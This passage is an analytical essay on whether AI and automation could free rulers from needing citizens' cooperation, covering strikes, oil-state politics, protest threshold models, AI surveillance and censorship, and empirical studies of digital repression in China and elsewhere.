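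Other rulers have outlasted strikes. In Belarus in 2020, state factories dismissed strikers, police arrested the organisers, and Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power. In Venezuela, a strike shut down much of the state oil company in the winter of 2002–03, and President Hugo Chávez fired about 18,000 of its employees and rebuilt production without them. Chávez won a recall vote in 2004, so the strikers may have been a minority trying to remove a popular president.

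Cases this famous can't show how often strikes succeed. They also can't isolate the effect of the strikes, since in Iran and Serbia huge crowds and wavering soldiers also put pressure on the ruler. But they suggest that a few thousand workers in the right place can matter more than a million elsewhere.

Refusing to pay taxes is harder than striking, because most employers deduct income tax before they pay wages. It is easier when the government bills households directly. Millions of Britons refused to pay the poll tax that Margaret Thatcher's government introduced in 1989 and 1990, and the unrest over it was one reason her party replaced her as leader in November 1990.

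A ruler can survive lost revenue for as long as there is money to pay the army, the police and essential officials. If those people cost *C* a month, normal revenue is *R*, a fraction *f* of it continues during a strike, and reserves are *S*, the money lasts for

$$T=\frac{S}{C-fR}\ \text{months, or indefinitely if } fR \ge C$$

Suppose a ruler normally collects 100 a month in revenue, spends 30 a month on essential payroll and has 60 in reserve. If a strike stops all revenue, the ruler can hold out for two months. If a tenth of revenue continues, the ruler can last three months, and if a fifth continues, six. If three-tenths continues, the reserves never run out. Strikers with four months of savings would win in the first two cases and lose in the others. A ruler might therefore become immune to strikes while most people still had jobs, as long as the automated part of the economy could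 run without the strikers, including power station workers.

### The record of states that live on oil

Some rulers already live on revenue that few of their citizens produce. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that those dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for more repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states might have been authoritarian anyway. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil harmed democracy only after the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil and began to keep most of the profit.

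If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is who receives the money. Automated factories that are owned by foreign investors and pay little tax would not help a ruler much.

A 2015 study by Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes gives weak support to the idea that rulers who don't need taxes can safely ignore the public. It found that oil wealth helps autocracies survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocratic groups, perhaps because it pays for larger armies. It did not find that oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely.

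Oil revenue is also volatile. Democratic Audit's *When authoritarian leaders start feeling insecure, nobody wins* (2016) reports that in countries where natural resources make up more than a quarter of the economy, authoritarian backsliding is about three times as likely when the economy shrinks as when it grows. A ruler funded by many automated industries might have a steadier income and so less need to crack down, but opponents would also have fewer crises to exploit.

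The biggest difference between oil states and states with advanced AI is that oil states still need people for almost everything except tax revenue. The Shah of Iran had one of the world's largest oil incomes, but striking oil workers helped bring him down. If AI and robots could replace oil workers, clerks and soldiers all at once, the danger would probably be greater than the history of oil states suggests.

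### When an economy no longer needs most people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work. Competition pushes firms to replace workers with AI. Workers then no longer receive most of the income, so people have less to spend or withhold. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. The companies that gain can also use their wealth to shape the laws that might have slowed the process. This could happen without anyone planning to seize power, even while the economy grows fast.

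Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that owners of capital have always depended on other people's labour and skills, and that governments built welfare states partly to avert revolution. If AI and humanoid robots ended that dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. He also thinks a few dominant AI companies could do the equivalent of calling a national strike by cutting a country off from services it needs, so executives rather than workers would have the power to halt an economy.

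The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* applies similar reasoning to ordinary strikes, which lose most of their force if withdrawing human labour barely reduces output. All three works explain how a constraint could disappear, but they offer little evidence on how much the need for workers restrains rulers.

### Power without work

Retired people keep political influence after they stop working, but this doesn't show that voting rights would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed. Retirees have almost no labour to withdraw, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians fear them. President George W. Bush won re-election in 2004 and still failed the next year to move part of Social Security, the American public pension, into private accounts. But retirees live in a society where other people still work, staff the courts and guard the ballot boxes, and many of those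 people expect to retire themselves.

Ownership might replace labour as a source of citizens' power. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while the state has collected most of the profits and saved much of the money in a public fund. Citizens who owned a share of automated production, directly or through such a fund, would still have income and property to defend. However, property protects its owners only while somebody enforces the law against the ruler. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when police arrested him in 2003, and the state later took over most of his oil company.

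Laws and voting rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them, since officials and soldiers may obey a constitution out of habit or belief. This seems the strongest reason to think a well-established democracy could automate its economy and stay democratic. It requires that there still be officials and soldiers who could act on that belief, or that the AI systems replacing them reliably obey the constitution.

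### Labour's share of income

If workers are losing leverage, we might expect their share of national income to fall. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to about 53% in 2019.

These figures aren't comparable with the 60% or so that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives as the historical American share, because the 60% figure includes an estimate for the labour of the self-employed. The fall up to 2019 came too early for modern AI to have caused it. Economists have blamed offshoring, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies that employ relatively few people. The AI boom could lower the share further without replacing many workers, because companies selling chips and computing power make large profits.

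Even if AI did cause a fall in workers' share of national income, the fall would be a poor measure of their power over a ruler. Kolubara's miners earned a tiny part of Serbia's national income but could have left half the country without electricity. Another country might pay most of its income to workers the government could replace within a month. A better measure would be the share of government revenue and essential services that would survive a general strike of several months, together with the size of the ruler's reserves. Finance ministries publish some of the data needed to estimate this, and past strikes in single industries can provide more.

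This channel would clearly have failed if a ruler lost an election by a wide, independently documented margin, stayed in office, and kept the security forces paid and the power stations running through a general strike that outlasted the strikers' savings.

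## Whether mass protest can still form under AI surveillance

A strike works only if the government needs the strikers, but almost anyone can add to a protest. Protesting is dangerous in a small crowd and fairly safe in a huge one, so each person's decision depends on what others do. Sudria could go decades without a mass protest even if most Sudrians would march as soon as enough of their neighbours did. Social scientists call this a coordination problem.

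### One threshold in a hundred

Crowds can form when each person waits for a certain number of others to join first. Granovetter called that number the person's threshold. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them join the protest. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with a threshold of 0 would protest alone.

In general, let *N(r)* be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or less. A crowd of *r* people keeps growing while *N(r)* is larger than *r*, and stops at the first size where

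$$N(r) = r$$

In the original group, *N(r)* is always *r* + 1, so one more person is ready to join at each step. After the change, *N*(1) = 1, and the crowd stops growing at one person. The change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, too little for any survey to detect.

The economist Timur Kuran explained where thresholds come from in a 1991 article on the East European revolutions of 1989. In his account, people weigh the danger of openly opposing the regime against the discomfort of pretending to support it. The danger shrinks as the opposition grows, and a person's threshold is the size of opposition at which the discomfort outweighs the danger. Because people hide their real views, neither the ruler nor the dissidents can tell how close a cascade is. Kuran cites a survey taken four months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had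 totally surprised them.

Preference falsification, here pretending to support a ruler, does more to prevent protest than silence does. A Sudrian shopkeeper who opposes the president but hangs the president's portrait in the window gives the neighbours false information, whereas saying nothing would give them none. The portrait may also be the reason that the shop next door has one.

### Arrests, fear and hidden crowds

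Surveillance can stop the cascade by removing the people who would start it, by raising everyone's threshold, or by hiding how large the crowd is. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, any one of these is enough. If police arrest the person with threshold 0, nobody comes. If fear of cameras adds one to every threshold, nobody comes either. If people at home hear about only half of those in the square, the first person comes, but the person with threshold 1 doesn't hear about it and stays home, so the crowd never grows.

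Few societies are this finely balanced. Suppose instead that thresholds run from −10 to 89, where a negative threshold means that someone would march alone even if marching became somewhat more dangerous. Eleven people now start the protest, and it can still grow if the danger rises somewhat. The table shows the final size of the crowd.

| | Thresholds 0 to 99 | Thresholds −10 to 89 |
|---|---|---|
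| No surveillance | 100 | 100 |
| Police arrest the most willing person | 0 | 99 |
| Police arrest the eleven most willing | 0 | 0 |
| Fear adds 10 to every threshold | 0 | 100 |
| Fear adds 11 to every threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Censors hide a tenth of the crowd | 1 | 100 |
| Censors hide half of the crowd | 1 | 21 |

The rows about fear matter most for measurement. In the group with slack, raising every threshold by ten has no visible effect, but raising them by eleven ends protest completely. An assessor who finds protests as large as ever after five years of new cameras therefore can't conclude that the cameras did no harm.

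The model leaves out several complications. People care more about whether their friends are going than about the total turnout. Police violence can lower thresholds by causing outrage, as well as raise them by causing fear. A large country also has many possible first movers in many towns, and a protest that fails can start again days later. These complications make it unlikely that one arrest would decide a country's future, but a sudden change is still possible.

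### When each tool acts

Network mapping comes earliest, before anyone has announced a protest. Software can use call records and phone locations to identify who connects one group of activists to another, and police can then arrest or threaten those people. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, cites a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. Surveillance cameras clustered where opposition parties organise, and the researchers found little evidence that they reduced crime. Bencherif gives a hypothetical example in which the state detects a Sunday protest on Saturday. The police may not need to break it up, because the organisers know that the state has seen them.

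Prediction can help a government stop a protest in the last days before it happens. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, which analysed posts on the Chinese platform Weibo from 2009 to 2013, found that most protests could be predicted one day ahead, which is enough time to close a square. Chinese users wrote more freely then than they do now, so the same method might work less well today. But organisers can't keep a mass protest entirely secret, because they have to tell thousands of strangers where and when to come. Encrypted messages are therefore much better at protecting a small committee's plans than a mass protest.

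Automated censorship can block messages while news is still spreading. In September 2025 an open microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Censoring private messages in this way can keep people from hearing about a protest from their friends. A leading Chinese internet company sells an automated censorship system, which *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) analyses. Governments can also create false supporters. The Weibo study estimated that 600,000 government-affiliated accounts wrote 4% of all posts on political and economic issues, and language models now make such posts much cheaper to write.

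Police can identify protesters during a protest or afterwards. Moscow's metro cameras helped police find Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court. Identification deters people only if they expect the regime to survive and punish them, so it should deter the first thousand protesters far more than the last hundred thousand, who join when that looks less likely.

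Three of these tools act largely before a protest forms, so their overall effect is hard to judge by observing protests. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) examines this effect using a game-theoretic model in which technology helps opponents to mobilise and also helps the government to stop them beforehand. In their analysis, prevention becomes more likely to succeed. The model can show that this result follows from plausible assumptions, but not how large the effect is in any real country.

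### The calibration dilemma

The main argument that AI will not prevent protest comes from Anastasopoulos and Lian, who call it the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Somebody has to choose how suspicious a person must look before the police act. A low cut-off can turn loyal or indifferent people into opponents, and a high one misses real threats, so rulers swing between the two ("threshold whiplash").

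They give three reasons why better technology will not remove the dilemma. Real threats are rare, so false alarms will outnumber them. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, for example by leaving their phones at home. And local officials distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and inventing threats when they want vigilance.

China's covid health codes are the main example. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could keep someone off trains or inside their home. Some people got a red code with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. Local officials could also change the codes by hand. In June 2022, customers of several failing rural banks in Henan province were travelling to demand their savings when their codes turned red. Hundreds of depositors still protested there the following month, and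 the protest ended in violence.

In October 2022, banners appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing attacking covid controls and calling Xi Jinping a dictator. In late November, a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Ürümqi, which was under lockdown, and many Chinese believed the lockdown had stopped residents from escaping. Over the following weekend, people in several cities gathered holding blank sheets of paper, in what became known as the White Paper protests. The sheets had no forbidden words for censors to detect, but people understood what they meant. On December 7, the government announced its largest easing of covid rules since the pandemic began, while police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

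These events are good evidence that crowds can still form in the most heavily monitored large country in the world. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that digital control has not been enough to control offline behavior, even in China. But the events are weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. The health codes mostly applied rules about infection and travel, and did not try to predict dissent. The problem in Henan was that officials abused the system, not that it made mistakes. People were also angry about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular even if the codes had been perfectly accurate.

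The protests also didn't test whether a crowd could remove China's ruler. Some people in Shanghai shouted for Xi to step down, but most of the anger was about covid policy. The gatherings ended within days once police filled the streets. The protesters had an advantage that opponents of a ruler seldom have. Lockdowns had given hundreds of millions of people the same grievance at the same time, and they knew that others shared it, which solved much of the coordination problem.

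### How much better AI would change

The argument from rare threats is arithmetic, so it is possible to check how much it depends on the numbers. If a fraction *p* of people are real threats, and a system flags a fraction *d* of them and a fraction *f* of everyone else, then the share of flagged people who are real threats is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

Anastasopoulos and Lian suppose that one person in 10,000 is a threat and that the system is 99% accurate, so it flags 99% of threats (*d* = 0.99) and 1% of everyone else (*f* = 0.01). About 1% of the people it flags are real threats, as in the search for one leaker among 10,000 officials.

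They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events", but a better system can lower *f*, the false alarm rate in the formula. Suppose it still detects 99% of threats but raises one false alarm per 10,000 innocent people instead of one per 100. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats and about 100 innocent people, so about half of those flagged would be real threats.

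AI can also do the follow-up review. Suppose a second system examines each flagged person's messages, travel and contacts, then keeps the flag on 95% of the real threats and clears 99% of the innocent people.

| Per million people | One false alarm per 100 | One false alarm per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share who are real | 1% | 50% |
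| Real threats left after review | 94 | 94 |
| Innocent people left after review | 100 | 1 |
| Share who are real after review | 48% | 99% |

The review helps this much only if it uses new evidence, because a second system that reads the same ambiguous message as the first will often make the same mistake.

A rich state might be able to handle the alerts from even the worse system. A single scan of 1.4 billion people would produce about 14 million alerts. If a human reviewer took half an hour over each, about 4,000 full-time staff could clear them in a year. Monthly scans would need about 47,000 staff. China already spends heavily on domestic security. Law cites an estimate of 1.33 trillion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget. Poorer governments could not hire on this scale, so they stand to gain the most from automated review.

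Law reports that human censors in China still make the final judgement in ambiguous cases. Leaked documents describe a similar arrangement in censorship and surveillance systems that China exports, where AI flags suspicious users and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. Governments do not publish their false alarm rates, so outsiders can't tell which column of the table is closer to the truth.

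Some errors would remain however good the software became. Whether someone who will join a protest only after 50 others have will do so next month depends on what those others do, and that information isn't in anyone's phone. But a ruler only needs to find the few who would go first, and the police already know many of them from earlier protests. People with no record are harder to find. The man who hung the banners on Sitong Bridge, whom supporters named as Peng Lifa, was not a well-known dissident. Police took him away at once, but photographs had already spread, and protesters repeated his slogans six weeks later.

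Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, but a ruler can prevent mass protest with a system that is far from perfect. False alarms also do a ruler less harm when the response to an alert is mild, such as a warning phone call or a few days' ban on train travel. Their strongest remaining points, that people adapt and officials cheat, don't depend on how rare threats are.

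### What censors can't learn from frightened people

In a 2023 paper, the political scientist Eddie Yang described another limit on AI, which he called the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". An AI censor learns from examples to recognise dissent. The more a government punishes dissent, the fewer people express any, and the fewer examples the censor has to learn from.

Yang tested this on 10 million Weibo posts. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023), the posts came from the start of the covid pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain pandemic topics, so people had less reason to watch what they wrote. Yang used a Chinese social media company's censorship model to score how politically sensitive each post was. He could then simulate repression by changing how much people censored themselves or faked their opinions, and measure how well an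 AI performed when trained on the remaining posts.

The AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased. Its accuracy fell most in a simulated crisis, when people stop pretending and write things the AI has rarely seen. That is also when a ruler most needs to hide the size of a crowd. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that giving the AI more posts of the same censored kind barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Beijing could not censor, improved its accuracy significantly, but it still performed much worse than an AI trained on uncensored Weibo posts. Yang reached the same conclusions in a later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

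The Twitter result suggests how governments might escape the dilemma. Yang pointed out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) that data from countries without censorship could make censorship more efficient. Large language models have learned from enormous amounts of text from those countries. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that they could be turned into accurate detectors of political dissent with only a few examples. A government that starts from one of these models doesn't need thousands of angry posts from its own citizens. The handicap Yang measured is therefore probably smaller in 2026, though repeating his experiment with current models would be much better evidence than this reasoning.

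Current models would still struggle to recognize a protest symbol that nobody has used before. Once censors learn that protesters are using blank paper, they can block every picture of a blank sheet, though this also blocks many unrelated pictures. Whether a protest can form around a new symbol therefore depends on whether enough strangers learn it before the censors do. In China in November 2022, this was decided over about a weekend.

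Not knowing what people think also doesn't necessarily put a ruler in danger. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that when a regime is repressive enough, the opposition can't tell how popular the ruler is either. Sudria's president may not know how many people would march, but Sudrians don't know either, and their uncertainty keeps them at home.

### AI in protesters' hands

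Feldstein and Joshi credit technology with helping people unseat rulers in several cases, and Nepal's is the most informative about how crowds form. The government blocked 26 social media platforms on September 4, 2025. Young people, already angry about corruption, protested in the streets on September 8, and police killed at least 19 of them. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. When a government blocks everyone's apps on the same day, people across the country learn that they share a grievance, whereas deleting single posts keeps a grievance hidden.

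Activists' documented uses of AI itself are more modest. The Journal of Democracy describes the fact-checkers Full Fact and Logically, which use AI to analyse claims, and HURIDOCS, which uses it to organise and verify evidence of human rights abuses. Such work can give people reasons to protest and help convict officials later, but it does little to bring a crowd together on a particular day.

Activists have been slow to adopt AI. The Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) reports that most civil society groups have done little sustained planning or training for it. Earlier movements were quicker to use the media of their time. In Poland, the opposition newspaper helped Solidarity grow to millions of members.

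The most useful applications may be those that directly affect thresholds. Software that estimates a crowd's size from many people's photographs could counter a state broadcaster's report of a few hundred troublemakers. AI could also do much of the planning, translation and legal advice that once took a large committee, which would leave fewer organisers for the state to find through network mapping. Automation would then make a movement less dependent on people whom the police can arrest, much as it makes a ruler less dependent on officials, but a protest would still need as many people in the square.

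Activists face practical obstacles that governments don't. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the most capable models often run on company servers, so using them means sending sensitive information to a third party. Many of the models that activists could run on their own computers come from firms in authoritarian countries and may have hidden restrictions. Bencherif adds that the state and its foreign suppliers own the cameras, the data and the computing power, and thinks a few civic apps cannot match them.

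Cheap defences against identification still work to some extent. Hong Kong's protesters used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian also recommend publicising surveillance systems' mistakes, because people who believe the state sees everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching. Publicising mistakes should lower people's thresholds for joining a protest, but it could get them arrested if they rely on mistakes the police have since fixed.

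An assessor could conclude that surveillance had made mass protest impossible only after several events that would normally draw a crowd, such as a stolen election or a deadly official blunder. Each time, there must be independent evidence that most people wanted the ruler gone and were trying to organise, and the police must still have stopped every gathering before strangers could join it.

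## What digital repression has done to protest and regime survival so far

Governments were filtering websites, reading social media posts and shutting down the internet long before today's AI, so there is already evidence on whether such tools work. The main statistical studies cover 2001 to 2020. Governments can buy much more capable systems in 2026, but these studies are a starting point for judging what those systems might do.

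### Why the obvious comparison fails

Governments repress where they expect trouble, so repression and protest can rise together even when repression works. Suppose monitoring cuts a city's yearly chance of a protest by 20 percentage points, and police install it only in restless cities, where the chance would otherwise be 70%. In calm cities, the chance is 40%. An analyst would find protests in 50% of the monitored cities and 40% of the others, and might conclude that monitoring causes protest, a mistake called reverse causation. Kulichkina et al. (2026) describe protest and repression on social media as a continuing exchange of action and response, so data from a single moment can't show which came first.

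The comparison can also make repression look more effective than it is. A government that runs out of money may lose its censors shortly before it loses power. Weak censorship then seems to have caused its fall, although the lack of money caused both.

Censorship can also hide protests from researchers, who mostly learn of them from news reports and social media. If a government cuts off the internet during a march and no reporter hears about the march, it is missing from the data, and the shutdown appears to have prevented it.

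### An index built from expert ratings

Frantz and colleagues used six ratings by country experts to score digital repression in each autocracy and year. The ratings cover how much the government:

- censors political posts on social media;
- monitors political content there;
- shuts down social media platforms;
- shuts down the internet;
- blocks political websites;
- has people using platforms that it or its agents control.

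None of the six questions covers facial recognition or AI. The index measures what governments do, so Frantz and colleagues built a separate index of what governments are able to do. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, repress more than their technical capacity would suggest, because switching off the internet takes little skill. The researchers adjusted for capacity because a competent state might be both better at censorship and harder to overthrow for other reasons.

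The six ratings agree closely with one another but not with outside evidence. The experts' rating of internet shutdowns has a correlation of only 0.15 with one independent count of shutdowns and 0.27 with another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The two counts are also only weakly correlated with each other (0.24). Frantz and colleagues suggest that the counts include local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts rate the country as a whole.

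The experts also score each year knowing how it ended. They recorded a large drop in Tunisia's digital repression in 2011, the year protesters drove out Ben Ali. Comparing that score with the events of 2011 would make the drop appear to precede his fall, although it came afterward. Frantz and colleagues therefore compared each year's events with the previous year's score.

Hindsight can still affect the ratings despite this one-year lag. The first version came out in 2019 and covered the years from 2000, so experts rated much of the period long after the events. Someone who knows that a regime collapsed in 2011 may remember its controls in 2010 as weaker than they were, which would make digital repression look more protective of regimes than it was.

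### What happened to protest

Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression reduces protest by comparing each regime with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries such as China and Togo. They found that a one-unit increase in digital repression, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of at least one anti-government protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a usual 58%. The number of protests, measured separately, fell by roughly 6% to 10%.

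The direction of this result is fairly reliable, but its size is not. Every alternative model in the paper's appendix also links digital repression to less protest, though some of the estimates could be due to chance. In the simplest models, the estimated fall is 13 to 35 points rather than 5.

Unreported protests could account for the smaller estimate. A fall of 5 points from 58% means about one in twelve protest years becomes a year without a protest. If more censorship kept every protest in those years out of the news, the data would show the same fall even though nobody had stayed at home. The study also counts protests as small as 50 people, which have rarely brought down a ruler.

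Frantz and colleagues illustrate the effect with Cambodia. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook and closed internet cafés in one province. In late 2014 it set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online, and in 2015 it passed a law giving it more power over telecoms companies. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one in 2017.

The timing supports the argument less well than the totals do. The movement had begun to fade by July 2014, according to the paper itself, before the Cyber War Team or the new law existed. That month the opposition also struck a deal with the government and ended its boycott of parliament. Soldiers and police had also used force against protesters, so the effect of digital repression can't be isolated in this case.

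### Violence aimed at fewer people

Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings tended to increase when a regime's digital repression did. Increases in digital repression also predicted increases in violence the next year, but increases in violence did not predict more digital repression. The evidence so far favours the idea that digital repression makes violence less risky for rulers, because they can identify organisers and hurt them without enraging everyone else. It gives less support to the idea that digital repression makes violence less necessary by preventing protests.

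That order of events counts against simple reverse causation, but a ruler may have already decided on a crackdown and started with the internet because that is quickest. The amount of extra violence is also very uncertain. Frantz and colleagues tried several measures of violent repression and found an increase with all of them, but its size varied widely. Year-to-year changes in two of the leading measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

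Anita Gohdes studied the same question within Syria in *Repression Technology* (2020). Gohdes used software to sort records of killings by the government into targeted and indiscriminate ones, then compared them with how much internet access each area had. A larger share of the killings was targeted where people had more access. Gohdes argues that an open connection lets the state watch its opponents, while a shutdown makes it harder for them to organise but also limits that surveillance. However, the government did not cut access at random. If it cut the internet in towns it was about to shell, the pattern would partly reflect its military plans.

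Xu Xu's *To Repress or To Co-opt?* (2021) suggests that surveillance reduces a government's need to spend money on keeping the public content. A ruler who can't tell opponents from supporters has to buy off both, for instance with better public services, whereas surveillance lets the ruler identify the opponents and arrest them instead. Xu tested this on Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. After introducing it, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

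Xu's result is evidence for Popper's point that rulers who are hard to remove have less reason to keep people content. It also means surveillance could increase the number of people who want a ruler gone while making it harder for them to act. An index that measured only repression would not show that public services had become worse.

### What happened to regimes

Fewer protests and better-aimed violence should help a regime last longer, but the evidence that they did is weak.

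| Outcome and comparison | Usual yearly chance | Change with one unit more digital repression |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, same regime over time | 58% | 4 to 6 points lower |
| Collapse, some regimes against others | 3.7% | about 1.3 points lower |
| Collapse, same regime over time | 3.7% | about 0.4 points lower, which could be due to chance |

A fall of 1.3 points would remove more than a third of the risk of collapse. But Frantz and colleagues obtained a clear result with only one statistical method, and two methods that are more common gave estimates that could be due to chance. Even the main estimate is borderline. They mark it as statistically significant in an appendix table but describe it as not significant in the accompanying text.

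The effect on protest is also too small to explain a fall of 1.3 points. If one in twelve protest years disappears, and protest accounts for 23% of collapses, the risk of collapse should fall by about

$$\tfrac{1}{12}\times 0.23\times 3.7\% \approx 0.07 \text{ percentage points}$$

Even the largest estimate, 35 points less protest, would lower the risk of collapse by only about half a point, assuming the prevented protests would have been as dangerous to the ruler as those that took place. If digital repression explains the difference in durability between regimes, it must either be especially good at stopping the most dangerous protests or protect rulers in some other way, such as by exposing disloyal insiders. If it doesn't, the regimes that repress most online were probably already more durable for reasons the study did not measure.

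Comparing each regime with itself is a better guide to cause and effect, but it does not rule out an effect of digital repression on survival. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.2 points in the yearly risk of collapse, a reduction of nearly a third, to a rise of about 0.4 points. Only 35 collapses had the data this analysis needed, and Frantz and colleagues conclude that this is too few to find a consistent pattern.

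### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) come closer to measuring what AI itself did. Their *AI-tocracy*, a different work from the censorship study of the same name, looks at police purchases of facial recognition in China. It uses 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. These episodes include public demands and threats, such as the threat of a boycott, and the paper's averages suggest that only about a quarter were protests.

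The researchers also searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's averages, that is about 0.7 more contracts for about 18 more episodes of unrest.

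A booming city might have both more unrest and more money for its police, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather but gives the police no direct reason to buy software. Weather matters only when people have something to protest about, so the researchers combined local conditions with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, or a little over one contract. Police in China therefore do buy surveillance because of unrest, as in the example of restless and calm cities.

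This also means that simply comparing cities with more and less AI would not show whether it works. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually led to unrest, and found that it led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from local wealth or a general interest in technology.

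This is the best evidence so far that AI reduces unrest, but it has limits. The weather is close to random, but police forces did not buy AI at random. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, so the cameras and software together, rather than the software alone, may explain the result. Beraja and colleagues say they do not take their findings to mean that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

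Their measure of unrest also depends on news reports. They argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and they find similar purchasing patterns for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in how sensitive they are. But if police forces that bought facial recognition also became better at keeping local unrest out of the news, the data could show a decline even if the actual amount of unrest had not changed.

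They also found that police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and that their workforce shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This bears directly on the cooperation argument because it is rare evidence of AI reducing the number of people a government needs for repression. However, the finding concerns hiring rather than obedience, and a desk officer can still refuse to pass on a name.

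Governments that buy AI for repression may also help improve it. Two years after their first contract from a prefecture with recent high unrest, Chinese AI companies had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, some of it for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Autocracies that buy from them benefit from China's spending without having to develop the technology themselves.

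### More protest in China, or better records of it?

Recorded protest in China has been rising, but this does not contradict the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), which describes itself as the only public database of protest in the country, logged 5,343 events in 2025, up 44% from 3,704 in 2024. Surveillance may have prevented some protests while unpaid wages caused many more. Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures facing similar pressures, whereas a national total also reflects changes in those pressures.

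Part of the rise is probably real, because it was largest among groups hit by the weak economy. Labour protests grew by 58% in 2025, and rural protests, mostly over land, by 70%. In official figures, the number of pay disputes that workers filed with local labour offices also rose, from 109,000 in 2007 to 665,000 in 2024. But that increase averages about 11% a year and the figures stop before 2025, so they support a long upward trend rather than a 44% jump in one year.

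Better recording could explain some of the rest. In Freedom House's *Q&A*, Kevin Slaten, who leads the research, says the team works daily to document posts before censors delete them, sometimes within minutes. The team now also uses a machine-learning algorithm to find events. But cuts in US foreign funding took the database offline for part of 2025, so extra resources seem unlikely to have produced that year's record total.

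Freedom House checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that censors had removed two-thirds of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample excludes posts that disappeared before the team found them. Censors deleted 81% of the posts that showed violence against protesters, so the surviving posts make protest look safer than it is.

The count fell in 2026. Freedom House logged 846 events in the second quarter, 45% fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the third-quarter figure as 948, down 33%. That is close to the 937 events Freedom House logged in the third quarter of 2024.

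Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February 2026. It estimates that the number of protest posts on Douyin then halved. This explanation is plausible, but the drop in posts isn't enough to confirm it, because fewer protests would also produce fewer posts. Posts and recorded events fell by roughly the same proportion, which is consistent with either fewer protests or censors removing everything about a given protest at once.

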